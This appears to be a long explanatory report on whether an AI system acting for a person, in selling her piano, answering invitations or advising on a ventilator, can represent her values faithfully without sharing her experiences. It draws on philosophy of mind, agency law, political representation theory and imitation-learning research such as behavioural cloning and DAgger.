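# Can a system act faithfully on a person's values without sharing their experiences?

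## What the question asks and the terms it needs

People often act on someone else's behalf. An estate agent sells a house for its owner, and a daughter tells the doctors what her unconscious father would have wanted. Each makes a decision that belongs to another person, and does it well only by deciding as that person would want. Software has begun to do such work too. Can one act well for another person without having felt what that person has felt, or perhaps without ever having felt anything? Philosophers of mind and medical ethicists have worked on parts of this problem for decades, and AI researchers more recently. In this report, the *principal* is the person on whose behalf someone or something acts, and the *stand-in* is the human, institution or machine that acts.

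Ana, a hypothetical seventy-year-old, is moving to a smaller flat. She gives an AI system access to her mail, her calendar and twenty years of messages, and asks it to sell her piano and answer her invitations. She also tells it that if she ever falls into a coma, it should advise the doctors on whether to keep her on a ventilator. A bad sale would lose her some money and upset her, and she would hear about a rudely refused invitation within the week, but she may never be able to say anything about the ventilator. If Ana had given these jobs to her sister instead, her sister would be her *surrogate* in the hospital, a human who makes medical decisions for a patient unable to make them.

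### Values, preferences and choices

Suppose Ana is selling the piano and accepts a student's offer over a higher one from a dealer. Her choice is a single act that expresses a preference for the student over the dealer. Behind that preference is a value, something Ana cares about and would give as her reason. In this case, she wants someone to go on playing the piano.

The difference matters when a stand-in faces a case Ana never did. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a preference is mathematically just an ordering of two options, which doesn't include why one ranks higher. Someone who knows only that Ana put the student above the dealer cannot tell what she would say to a school, or to a collector who would keep the piano under a sheet. The paper suggests modelling a decision in three steps: a person evaluates the options separately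 under each thing she cares about (here the money and the playing), weighs these evaluations against one another, and then acts. Her values shape the evaluations, and weighing them produces her preferences. Sometimes the weighing gives no complete ranking. For example, a person choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort without political freedom may find neither option better, without finding them equal.

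Values also differ from wants. In *The ability to value*, a paper on when patients are fit to decide for themselves, Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024) observe that a person can want something while thinking it unimportant, or even while wishing she did not want it, but she cannot value it in that way. In their example, someone who would rather skip the trip to the clinic goes for a flu shot anyway because her household's health matters more to her than her convenience. She can cite that value to justify her decision as well as to explain it. Values also tend to be stable and usually change gradually. Scholars disagree about how much reflection valuing takes. According to *The problem of value change*, Jongsma and colleagues think that values have to develop over time, while Jaworska thinks a person with a failing memory can still value things if she can judge what is best for her.

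A person's choices can conflict with their values for several reasons. One is habit. Ana may have accepted her old department's Christmas dinner invitation for fifteen years without asking herself whether she still wanted to go. Another is error. She sells to the dealer because she thinks he will restore the piano, and he strips it for parts. A third is pressure, which can be internal. Harcarik and colleagues describe a patient who wants treatment but whose terror of needles overrides every other consideration at the moment of decision. In another of their cases, a man with schizophrenia agrees to a pacemaker when a reassuring senior cardiologist talks to him, then repeatedly refuses over two days when a junior doctor comes to take him to the operating room. Inferring his values from his choices would give different answers depending on which doctor was with him.

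So a choice is often good evidence about a value, but it is sometimes misleading. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) criticises models built on preferences alone for, among other faults, equating addiction with authentic preference. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) also notes that behaviour gives reliable information only about choices that people meet in real life. Ana has never been in a coma, so her behaviour is not reliable evidence of what she would want in one. Developers still rely on preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes the standard methods of training language models on human feedback as substituting preferences for values.

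### Three tests of fidelity

*Fidelity* is how well a stand-in's acts fit the principal's values. We can judge it by whether the stand-in's choices match the principal's, whether their reasons match, or whether the principal endorses the acts. These tests can give different results.

The simplest test is matching choices, which checks whether the stand-in did what Ana would have done. Medicine has a version of it in *substituted judgement*, the standard that a surrogate should decide as the patient would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates that standard into a counterfactual question about what the patient would have chosen and a moral claim that the right decision is the one that corresponds to the answer. The test is awkward because what Ana would have done includes her lapses. If she would have given in to a pushy dealer, a stand-in that gives in to him has matched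 her choice.

The test of matching reasons is whether the stand-in acted on the considerations that Ana would have acted on. Suppose the system sells to the student because the student can collect on Tuesday. Ana wanted that sale, so the outcome doesn't show that the system's reason was different from hers. But the next time, when the dealer can collect on Monday, the system will sell to the dealer. The system can also act on Ana's reason and reach a decision she wouldn't have made. Suppose it turns down a birthday party for her because she has been ill and would do the friendship no good by turning up exhausted. Ana does value her friendships, but she would have gone to the party.

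Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, designed an experiment around this distinction. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisors. In one dilemma, the user must choose between a close friend's birthday and preparing for a presentation at work. For a participant who ranked kindness above achievement, one advisor said to go because being there shows care. A second said to go because it would look competent and help her reputation. The third said to stay at home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself. When asked which advisor they would consult, participants chose the one that gave their reasons but the opposite decision 40% of the time, the one that matched both 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the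 time.

The study's design limits its evidence about fidelity in two ways. First, the "matching" decision was the one that best fit a participant's questionnaire scores, and nobody checked it against what that participant would have done. Second, the study recorded only the reasons the advisors stated. A stand-in can state one reason and act on another, so giving an agreeable explanation is not enough to pass the test.

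Endorsement is separate from matching. It depends on whether Ana would approve if she knew what the stand-in had done and how. She might forgive a mismatch, and after the missed party she could well be grateful for it. She might also object to a perfect match. Suppose the system works out, correctly and for her own reasons, that she would refuse long-term ventilation, but does so by reading her letters to her late husband. Ana may be appalled that it read them. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* discusses a similar objection from the philosopher Mainz, that people have strong preferences about how others predict their preferences. A patient may not want anyone to infer her treatment preferences from her social media posts, even if the inference is accurate.

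Endorsement also involves permission. Later in their study, Park and colleagues asked which advisor, if any, participants would use for new tasks such as making an apology or screening job candidates. An advisor that matched both their decisions and their reasons was always available, but participants chose no advisor in 12% of cases when it would only be consulted and in 38% when it would act for them. Participants had not seen how the advisors would handle these tasks, so their refusals were not judgments of performance. The refusals suggest that an advisor can match a person's decisions and reasons without having that person's permission to act.

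In the ventilator case, nobody can apply the endorsement test directly. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that the patient cannot confirm the answer now, and never will if she dies. If she recovers, they add, the illness may have changed her enough that her approval tells us little about what she would have said before. One substitute, which *Proxy consent to clinical research participation* credits to Phillips and Wendler, is to look for the decision that best fits the life the patient valued, rather than try to reconstruct the one she would have made. Critics reply that no inference can replace actual authorisation. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* holds that a predicted preference differs in kind from one that a patient has formed, thought over and approved for later use.

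### Experience, and a creature without any

None of these tests mentions feeling. To ask whether feeling matters, we need a way to discuss it separately from everything else in the mind.

*Phenomenal consciousness* is having experiences that feel like something to the one who has them, such as being in pain or smelling coffee. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Block (1995) says he cannot define it without circularity and can only point to examples. His main purpose is to distinguish it from access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and for controlling action and speech. The two are easy to confuse because they usually occur together. To show how access could occur without experience, Block starts with blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field but guess well above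 chance about what is there. He then imagines a patient who has learned to prompt himself, so that he simply finds himself knowing there is an X in front of him. This patient can reason about the X and act on it, but he has no visual experience of it. For the opposite case, Block describes someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a drill has been roaring outside for some time. On his account, she was hearing the drill all along, but the noise became available to her reasoning only when she noticed it.

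A *philosophical zombie* extends the blindsight case to a whole mind. It is a functional duplicate of a human being that takes in the same information, processes it in the same way and behaves identically, but feels nothing. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) gives the example of a zombie that touches a hot stove, screams and pulls its hand away, but feels no pain. Some philosophers use the word more strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* defines them as exactly like us in every physical respect, because only a physical duplicate without experience would threaten the view that everything is physical. The functional duplicate is enough for questions about stand-ins, but philosophers disagree about whether even that is possible. Functionalists hold that mental states just are patterns of causal relations among inputs, internal states and behaviour, so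 they think anything with the right organisation also has the experiences.

A zombie Ana would take the student's offer and give the same reason in the same words. If she could do Ana's three jobs as well as anyone could, feeling adds nothing to a stand-in's work. If something disqualifies her, it must be the missing experience or something that depends on it. No present AI system is a functional duplicate of a particular person, not even a *digital twin*, a model built from one person's data to answer or act as she would. A real system may therefore fail Ana for reasons unrelated to feeling. No one has settled whether any AI system has experiences, but one can still ask what would follow if none did.

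### What "shared experience" can mean

"Sharing someone's experiences" is ambiguous, and this seriously weakens arguments about stand-ins. The phrase can mean having any experiences at all. It can mean having had the same kind of experience, such as being on a ventilator or parting with an instrument after playing it for forty years. Or it can mean having lived from that person's point of view, with her memories, attachments and dread of hospitals.

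Each meaning gives a different question. Under the first, the question is whether a zombie could act faithfully for Ana. Every ordinary human has experiences in this sense, and so would the "Vulcans" Chalmers imagines in *Sentience and Moral Status*, who consciously see and think but never feel pleasure or pain. Under the second, the question is about *phenomenal knowledge*, the knowledge of what an experience feels like that comes from having had it. Humans often lack this knowledge. Mary, the colour scientist in a famous thought experiment, has many experiences but has never seen red. Under the third, the question is whether anyone but Ana can act faithfully for her.

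A human nurse in the system's place would meet the first condition, because she has experiences. She may also meet the second, if she once spent a week on a ventilator herself. Neither she nor Ana's sister could fully meet the third, however long they have known Ana. Someone who objects to the system because it "hasn't been through it" therefore needs to say which condition they mean, since the second would also disqualify many devoted relatives and the third would disqualify everyone.

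### Two opposed answers

One answer is that a faithful stand-in needs experience. On this view, a machine may predict that Ana would refuse the ventilator, but it cannot appreciate what she would be refusing, or why that should matter to anyone. Earp and colleagues report a medical version from Starke and Jox, who think that respecting a patient means understanding and applying her personal reasoning, and that this depends on a rich relational and narrative experience of the person. Philosophers have made broader claims about moral agency. Semler cites Himma, who holds that deliberation and understanding require consciousness, and Véliz, who calls algorithms "moral zombies" that cannot respond to reasons because they are not sentient. Rodogno holds that nobody understands that an act is wrong without experiencing moral emotions.

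The other answer is that correct behaviour is enough. On this view, Ana would have no complaint about a zombie nurse who always advised what Ana would have chosen. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* says that one way to respect a patient's autonomy is simply to "get the right answer". It describes a relative who correctly reports what the patient said she wanted without knowing her reasons, and suggests that few people would think it disrespectful to rely on that report. A more demanding version of this answer also requires the right inner workings, but not feeling. Semler defends a view like this, arguing that an entity without consciousness could act intentionally, possess moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons, but leaves open whether any existing AI system possesses concepts at all.

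## What makes an act count as done on someone's behalf

Both of these answers concern how well a stand-in decides, not what entitles it to decide. Suppose a neighbour who knows Ana's mind perfectly meets the student on the stairs and accepts the student's offer for the piano. He has chosen what Ana would have chosen, and for her reason, but Ana has not sold the piano. If an auctioneer she appointed sells it to someone she would never have picked, she probably has sold it. So a stand-in can have fidelity or authority without the other, and experience might matter to only one of them.

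### How authority passes to a stand-in

The law of agency governs people who act for others, such as estate agents and lawyers. The standard American summary of this judge-made law is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which courts often follow. Agency begins when a principal "manifests assent" to another person acting on her behalf and under her control, and that person agrees. If Ana keeps a wish to herself, nobody gains the power to act for her. But according to Kleinberger (2011), in *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency*, consent can be informal or even implied, so a remark to her sister over lunch could be enough.

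An agent has actual authority if, when she acts, she reasonably believes that the principal wants her to do so, and that belief matches what the principal has conveyed to her. A true belief from some other source isn't enough. The neighbour was right about the student, but he worked it out from years of knowing Ana, who never asked him to do anything about the piano.

Ana's words also set the scope of the authority, though rarely in full. In a teaching example from Open Casebook, an online library of law course materials, Adam agrees to auction Paul's hand-painted figurines. His authority covers what Paul expressly asked for and whatever is necessary or incidental to it, so he may accept bids, because an auction requires them. By the same reasoning, a stand-in selling Ana's piano may advertise it and arrange viewings, but may not add her late husband's violin to the sale just because a buyer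 asks. It also may not pass the job to another stand-in unless Ana has allowed that or given the impression that she has.

Instructions have gaps, and they go out of date. DeMott (2015), who drafted the Restatement as its Reporter, writes in *Defining agency and its scope* that an agent must interpret instructions as the agent reasonably understands the principal would wish when the agent is deciding how to act. Suppose Ana tells her agent in March to take the highest offer for her piano, and in April writes to a friend that she would hate it to end up in a hotel lobby. In May a hotel makes the highest offer. An agent who took the instruction literally would sell, but an agent following DeMott's standard would at least ask Ana first. Ana's letter could not have created authority, since she wrote it to someone else, but it can show what her instruction meant. DeMott describes the agent as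 an extension of the principal, not a substitute for her, because the principal can go on giving new instructions.

The agent also owes Ana a duty of loyalty and must act for her benefit in everything connected with the job. The agent may not take a commission from the buyer, secretly buy the piano, or use Ana's confidential information for personal ends. Ana can consent to such things, but only to a specific act or type of act, and only after the agent has disclosed the facts that would affect her judgement. Her consent to the sale itself can be much vaguer. Once she has told the auctioneer to sell, a sale within his authority binds her even if she now wants to keep the piano but hasn't yet told him.

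DeMott discusses a case that depended on whether this duty existed. Customers of the travel website Priceline bid for hotel rooms. Priceline accepted a bid only when it could get the room for less, then kept the difference without telling the customers. An agent could not lawfully have done that. The customers lost because the court did not accept that Priceline was their agent. Someone who uses a shopping assistant could easily make the same mistake and assume that a service dealing for its own profit is acting for her.

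Under the doctrine of ratification, a person can also later adopt an act that someone did for her without authority, and the law then treats it as though she had authorised it beforehand. The other person must have acted, or claimed to act, on her behalf, and she must know the material facts. Ana could ratify her neighbour's deal with the student. Ratification resembles the test of endorsement, but it requires Ana to find out about the deal and actually approve it, whereas the test requires only that she *would* approve if she knew.

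A principal can normally revoke an agent's authority at any time, even if she promised not to, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. Under the American Law Institute's rules, authority also ends without revocation when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer agree to the agent acting for her. If Ana's move falls through, for example, her stand-in should stop showing people the piano.

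These rules cause trouble in the ventilator case. A principal's loss of capacity ends her agent's authority once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found her to lack capacity. A written instrument can make the authority survive the loss or begin with it. Without one, any authority Ana gave her stand-in to act during a coma could lapse while she is unconscious. Even with one, the stand-in changes from an agent to a substitute, because DeMott's agent follows the principal's present wishes and takes fresh instructions, and an unconscious Ana can supply neither. Medicine's standard of substituted judgement is one attempt to say how a substitute should decide.

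All of this law applies between persons, including companies. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so when Ana's AI system accepts an offer, only a person behind the system can be bound by the sale or held to the duties. This determines who is legally responsible for the sale, but a system could still do an agent's work well or badly.

### How one person acts through another

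Legal rules determine when Ana is bound by what someone else does, but a philosopher may also want to know how one person's act can *be* another's. *Proxy Agency* (Ludwig 2017) starts with the example of a spokesperson. A group agrees on a message and appoints someone to deliver it, and her reading it out counts as the group's announcement. This is possible because the group has authorised both her and the message, and the audience recognises that she is speaking in that role.

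Ludwig explains the role of a spokesperson by comparing it to money and chess. People can buy bread with a piece of paper only because they collectively accept it as money, and a piece of wood is a king only because two players treat it as one. He calls these status functions. A spokesperson has a *status role*, which is a status function that a person carries out through her own intentional acts. Her words in that role have consequences that the same words from a passer-by would not have.

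The proxy may have a lot of freedom. Ludwig says that if I let someone manage my investments, I count as buying the shares she picks. I do not intentionally buy those particular shares, but I do intentionally handle my investments through her. This explains how Ana could decline an invitation she has never seen. She intentionally has her post answered, and the refusal is hers because it falls within what she authorised.

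On Ludwig's account, a guardian whom a court appoints to manage a child's assets is not the child's proxy, because the child has authorised nothing. This is so even though the guardian acts in the child's name and banks and buyers accept that. Ordinary speech fits this view. When my attorney sells my house, I have sold it, but when a guardian sells a child's shares, nobody would say that the child has sold them.

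If Ana appointed her sister to make medical decisions, then on Ludwig's account Ana refuses the ventilator *through* her sister. If the hospital turns to the sister only because she is next of kin, the sister refuses it *for* Ana. The cases differ because Ana appointed her sister beforehand in the first, even if the sister has the same memories and says the same words to the same doctor in both.

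Ludwig requires a proxy to accept the role and act intentionally in it, and philosophers disagree about whether any AI system can do that. But he also allows objects, such as a royal seal, to have status functions. If Ana and the buyers treat the system's messages as her offers, those messages can count as her offers, just as a sealed letter counted as the king's, regardless of what happens inside the system.

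### A perfect copy that Ana never appointed

In *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues define digital duplicates as AI models designed to emulate real people, whether living, recently dead or historical. Anyone with enough of a person's data can try to make one. Imagine that a company uses leaked messages to build a perfect duplicate of Ana, one that makes every choice she would make, for the reasons she would have. The duplicate writes to the student and accepts the offer.

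Ana has not sold her piano. The duplicate has no actual authority, because she never indicated that it could act for her. The student may reasonably believe that the message comes from Ana or someone she appointed, but in law such a belief creates apparent authority only if it is traceable to something the principal said or did. This belief is traceable to the company. Ana could still be liable if she carelessly caused the mistake, or if she knew the student was relying on it and took no reasonable steps to correct it. That liability would rest on her own conduct, so a crude copy that fooled the student would have exposed her to the same claim.

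Another reason to doubt that likeness could ever confer authority is that likeness is mutual. If resembling Ana let the duplicate sell her piano, then resembling the duplicate should let Ana sell its belongings, and two perfect duplicates could make binding commitments for each other. As the piano's owner, Ana can appoint someone to sell it without gaining any authority over that person's belongings.

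The duplicate does not replace asking Ana, even though we know she would have said yes. Until she says yes, she owes the student nothing and is free to hold out for more money or put the whole thing off until spring. We can correctly predict how she would use that freedom, but she keeps it until she agrees. Such predictions can still justify acting for someone who cannot be reached, as when a doctor treats an unconscious stranger. In Ludwig's terms, the doctor then acts for the patient, but the patient has not acted.

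The US Supreme Court faced a political version in *Hollingsworth v. Perry*, which DeMott also discusses. California's voters had approved an amendment ending the right of same-sex couples to marry, and when a federal court struck it down, the state's officials declined to defend it. The campaigners who had proposed the amendment tried to appeal in the state's place. Although they wanted what the majority had voted for on this issue, the Court held that they were nobody's agents, because they "answer to no one" and decided for themselves what to argue.

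Permission to make a copy of someone is also different from permission for the copy to act on their behalf. Ana might let a university build a duplicate of her for a study of ageing, knowing who will use it and what for, and keeping the right to have it switched off. The university would wrong nobody by building the duplicate, but it would need separate permission to have it answer her invitations.

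### Following instructions and using judgement

A stand-in with authority still has to know how far to rely on its own judgement. Political theorists have argued about this for centuries in connection with elected representatives. Hanna Pitkin set out the two sides in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). A *delegate* does what constituents have told her to do, or what she has good reason to think they want. A *trustee* does what she herself judges to be best for them, even if they disagree. (The word has a narrower meaning in law, where a trustee holds property for someone else's benefit.)

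A delegate and a trustee need to know different things. Suppose Ana tells her stand-in to sell her piano to anyone who plays and to refuse anything under two thousand pounds. A delegate can follow this instruction without knowing why Ana cares who plays, as long as it understands the instruction and notices if a change in circumstances means it no longer fits. A trustee needs to know why she cares, because it may have to choose between a school where forty children will play the piano roughly and a pianist who plans to move abroad and sell it again in a year. It has to know what Ana values, how she would weigh one value against another, and how each option would affect her. The stand-in that turned down the birthday party for her acted as a trustee.

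Pitkin thought that someone who only transmits people's instructions is a tool, and that someone who persistently ignores what they want has stopped acting for them, so neither represents them. She held that a representative must use judgement to act in people's interests, but must also remain responsive to them and owes them a good explanation for going against their wishes.

Mansbridge (2023), in *A Contingent ‘Yes’ Revisited*, called the categories of delegate and trustee "almost obsolete". They suited representatives who travelled by carriage to a distant capital, but constituents can now reach their representatives by email or social media. Mansbridge's ideal is a continuing exchange in which representatives and constituents respond to each other. An assistant that can message Ana in the middle of a negotiation comes close to this, and it should often just ask her. In the ventilator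 case, though, the assistant can't reach Ana, so the distinction between delegate and trustee matters again.

### When it helps to have lived it

Nothing so far requires a stand-in to have felt anything. The best political argument that it sometimes should have is in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, where Mansbridge (1999) asks when people do better with a *descriptive representative*, someone whose background mirrors their own. She stresses that the term covers shared experience as well as visible traits, so a former farmer is to that extent a descriptive representative of farmers.

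Her answer is a "contingent yes". Where people's interests are well known and the representative's job is to vote for them, she thinks the threat of losing the next election can be enough to make the representative do so. A right-handed politician will vote for left-handers' interests if enough left-handers will punish him for not doing so. Shared experience matters more when representatives have to deliberate, especially in two situations.

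The first is when people's interests have not yet taken shape, or are "uncrystallized", in her word. No party has a position, no candidate has campaigned on the matter, and constituents have given no instructions because they have not thought about it. The best a voter can do is pick someone likely to react as she would. In 1993 Senator Jesse Helms amended an unrelated bill to renew the United Daughters of the Confederacy's patent on a design that included the Confederate flag. Carol Moseley-Braun, then the only Black senator, objected fiercely and defeated the measure by persuading enough colleagues to change their votes. Mansbridge argues that it would otherwise have passed unnoticed, and that Moseley-Braun saw the flag and took offence because of a sensibility formed by experience. A delegate would have had no instructions to follow, and even a trustee with excellent judgement would not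 have noticed that there was anything to judge.

The other situation is distrust. In 1970 Birch Bayh was arguably the senator most sympathetic to the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposal to write sex equality into the US Constitution. He suggested wording modelled on the Fourteenth Amendment, but the campaigners rejected it as too weak. They distrusted him, and more so because a young man on his staff had reportedly called them "hysterical". Mansbridge thinks that Bayh's wording would have removed a doubt that later helped to defeat the amendment in the states, and that the campaigners might have accepted it from a woman. Both claims are speculative, and the wider evidence she reports is mixed. Claudine Gay found that African Americans were more likely to contact their representative in Congress if the representative was African American. Elizabeth Haynes repeated the study for women and found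 no such difference.

A shared background also does not guarantee that representatives will act on a group's behalf. Mansbridge cites Irene Diamond's finding that most women in New Hampshire's legislature, many of them older homemakers, did not see themselves as acting for women. Mansbridge also warns that voters can become less vigilant when a representative is like them. One Black member of Congress told the political scientist Carol Swain that his constituents were so loyal that they hardly scrutinized his performance.

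Some philosophers would go further than Mansbridge and say that outsiders lack a kind of understanding. Madva's *Equal Rights for Zombies?* (2019) cites Jeanine Weekes Schroer and Meena Krishnamurthy, who argue that racial oppression has a distinctive felt character. If they are right, Madva writes, white people find this oppression hard to understand partly because they have not experienced it, and perhaps cannot. He suggests that the same may hold for Americans trying to understand what it is like for Iraqis to hear drones regularly overhead. On this view, a representative who knew every statistic about drones could still underestimate what living under them is like.

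The flag vote supports this claim only in part. Moseley-Braun's experience helped her notice the problem and, Mansbridge adds, find the words to explain it. But the senators who changed their votes did not share that experience, and they could still act on what the flag meant once she had told them. They needed to hear from someone with the experience, which is a weaker requirement than having it themselves.

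### Who counts as sharing an experience

Even the weaker requirement is easy to get wrong. Táíwò, in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, describes a journalist, Helen, who offered to give him a story because she had "no idea what it's like to be Black". Táíwò is Black, but he was a tenure-track professor and the child of skilled immigrants, and he had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood Helen had in mind. She was deferring to him because of his race, though neither of them had had the experience in question.

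He thinks this error is systematic. Education, money and immigration law filter who gets into newsrooms and seminar rooms, so the members of a disadvantaged group who get in tend to differ from the rest in the respects that matter. Had he grown up in such a neighbourhood, he says, he and Helen probably wouldn't have been on the phone together. Deferring to whoever is present therefore tends to serve a group's most advantaged members, a result he calls "elite capture".

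Táíwò's main example is the poisoned water supply in Flint, Michigan. The emergency manager who oversaw the switch to the new water source was African American, like many of the residents, but this did not protect them. Táíwò writes that they needed the lead out of their water, rather than someone who understood how being poisoned felt. The residents got results by working with scientists who had laboratories and could show that the official report was false.

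Táíwò criticises deference but accepts the idea behind it, that people's social position can give them knowledge others lack. In his own example, Flint residents were the first to report that the water was discoloured and smelled wrong, because it came out of their taps. Flint therefore fits Mansbridge's argument better than it may seem to, since people with first-hand experience raised the alarm and people without it helped to establish the facts. Táíwò adds that someone choosing a stand-in because of its experience should check that it has had that experience. For example, being Ana's age and sex does not make a nurse a better judge of life on a ventilator.

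### Which roles need experience

Authority requires no experience on the stand-in's part in any of the three senses. It comes from Ana appointing someone and other people accepting the appointment. Banks and law firms already act for clients, and few people think that a firm feels anything beyond what its staff feel. This doesn't quite show that an agent could do without experience altogether, because firms act through humans who have it. An agent's legal duties, as the American Law Institute lists them, concern conduct: taking no secret benefits, keeping confidences, and staying within the authority given. A system can keep or break such rules whether or not there is a deeper kind of loyalty that only a feeling creature could have.

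A delegate needs to understand instructions, and someone who has never sold a piano can understand "nothing under two thousand pounds". Whether a trustee needs shared experience depends on the decision. People hire bankruptcy lawyers who have never been bankrupt, because the job requires knowledge of the law and of the client's priorities. A trustee deciding about a ventilator has to judge how bad months on one would be for Ana, and having had a similar experience might give the trustee something that testimony and records do not. None of these roles can require experience from Ana's own point of view, since only Ana has it.

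A descriptive representative has, by definition, had the same kind of experiences as the people represented. In Mansbridge's argument, shared experience serves several purposes, some of which may be achievable without it. Voters use a shared background to predict how a candidate will react because they have little other evidence, whereas a stand-in with twenty years of Ana's messages has much more. Shared experience also helps a representative notice what nobody has mentioned. Moseley-Braun's sensitivity to the flag came from experience, and one would have to test whether a system could acquire a similar sensitivity from what other people have written.

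Trust, by contrast, depends on what the principal believes about the stand-in. Ana may tell a nurse who has been on a ventilator things about her fear of suffocating that she would never type to a machine, because she thinks the machine has never been afraid. The machine would then know less about her and would probably represent her worse, even if she were wrong about it.

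## Copying a person's choices

The most direct way to build a machine that acts as Ana would is to have it copy what she has already done. Her twenty years of messages record thousands of choices: which invitations she accepted, how she answered a low offer for a bicycle, how long she kept a pushy salesman waiting. A *behavioural imitator* is a system trained or prompted to produce the choices a person would make, by any method. Building one requires no theory of what Ana values and no reference to feeling. If imitation could do everything she asked for, a stand-in would not need to have felt anything.

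### Learning from pairs

The standard method is *behavioural cloning*, which treats copying as supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that include the right answer. Each example pairs a situation with the action the person took, such as an email inviting Ana to a concert and the reply she sent. For any situation, the program gives a probability to each action she might take. Researchers call this mapping from situations to probabilities a *policy*. Training adjusts the policy until it gives high probabilities to the actions she took.

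More exactly, training minimises the sum of −log π(a | s) over all the recorded pairs, where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy π gives to action a in situation s. If the policy gives 90% to what Ana did, that pair adds about 0.1 to the sum. At 1%, it adds about 4.6, so training strongly penalises treating her real choices as nearly impossible. The formula has no term for whether a choice was wise or why she made it.

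*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) points out that language models learn from the same formula. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Fine-tuning a language model on Ana's letters means continuing its training on them, so it is behavioural cloning of Ana. Prompting is a looser version that doesn't change the model's parameters. Someone includes a few dozen of her letters in the model's input, and the model continues in the same manner. It learned how to imitate from its earlier training on other people's writing, and it uses the letters to identify whom to imitate.

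Chess is a good test of how well this works for one person, because websites record every move of millions of games. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) started with Maia, a program that predicts the moves of average players at a given strength, and trained it further on individual players' games. This raised its accuracy in predicting those players' moves by more than four percentage points on average. Given one player's moves from 100 games, the personal models could also identify that player from among 400 with 98% accuracy, although they were not trained to do so.

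Early personal models needed about 5,000 games to beat the general one, and fewer than 1% of players on the site have played that many. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, reduced this to 20 games. They first trained a model on players with long records, giving each player a list of numbers that adjusts the model's predictions. For a new player, they started with a similar player's numbers and refined them using the new player's few games. Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.2%. They also used the method to make language models mimic individual writers. The method works because people resemble one another, so a model of Ana can learn a good deal from other people's records.

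### How small errors grow

An imitator's actions change the situations it faces next, whereas a program that mislabels one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph it sees. Suppose the imitator sends the piano dealer a reply that sounds a little keener than Ana's would have. The dealer responds with a lower offer and a deadline. Ana was always reserved with dealers, so her messages contain no answer to an ultimatum. The imitator has to guess, and a bad guess takes it further from anything she has ever done.

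Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose the imitator chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations Ana would meet, and the job takes T steps. In the worst case, one slip leaves it in unfamiliar situations for the rest of the job, and it gets every later step wrong. A slip on the first step then leads to T mistakes, a slip on the second to T − 1, and a slip on the last to one. Multiplying each of these by ε and adding them up gives about εT²/2 expected mistakes, so a job twice as long has four times as many.

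Their actual bound is εT², twice as large, because the errors may be concentrated in the early steps. With an error rate of 0.001 and a job of 100 steps, we would expect 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 mistakes if errors did not compound, and about 5 if they compound and slips are equally likely at every step. But an imitator also averages 0.001 if it has a 10% chance of going wrong on the first step and no chance of slipping later while it stays on Ana's path. One run in ten then consists of 100 mistakes, for an average of 10 per run.

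In both compounding cases, about nine in ten runs contain no mistakes, so someone who watched the imitator handle five negotiations could easily see no mistakes.

The worst case assumes that the imitator never recovers from a mistake, but in many real jobs it can. For example, an apology can make up for a curt email. But compounding can be even worse when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, a 2025 paper, proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, whereas with separate tokens they grow at most polynomially.

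A language model's earlier errors can also make it more likely to err again. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns, and altered the record of the models' previous answers to contain more or fewer errors. The more errors the record contained, the more likely the models were to get the next sum wrong, and making the models larger did not fix this. The researchers suspect that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue an error-filled text with more errors. Models that reasoned at length before answering were not affected, so this kind of compounding is avoidable. However, sums have right answers, and reasoning that leads a model back to the right answer may not lead it back to the answer Ana would give.

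### Asking about the situations the imitator reaches

The obvious remedy is to ask Ana what she would do about the ultimatum. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) develops this idea into a procedure called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The imitator first learns by ordinary cloning. It then acts, and someone records the situations it gets into. Ana says what she would have done in each one, and the imitator trains again on her answers and all the earlier data. After a few rounds, the data cover situations that result from the imitator's mistakes as well as those Ana met herself.

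DAgger lowers the bound on the extra cost from εT² to roughly uεT, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the imitator reaches. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if Ana takes over immediately afterwards. If she could correct the error within a few steps, as with a clumsy reply to an invitation, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to the length of the job. If the damage is permanent, which is closer to what happens when the piano is sold to the wrong person, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

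DAgger also requires Ana to imagine facing an ultimatum she would never have provoked and say how she would respond. Her answer is a prediction of her own behavior rather than a record of it, but it is probably still better than the imitator's guess.

Answering such questions all day would defeat the purpose of having a stand-in. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, describes ways to ask for help less often. One variant, ThriftyDAgger, asks only when several versions of the policy disagree, which suggests that the situation is new, or when the estimated chance of finishing the task drops. In another, HG-DAgger, a human watches and takes over when the policy performs poorly. Ana's system could answer the concert invitations by itself but show her the ultimatum.

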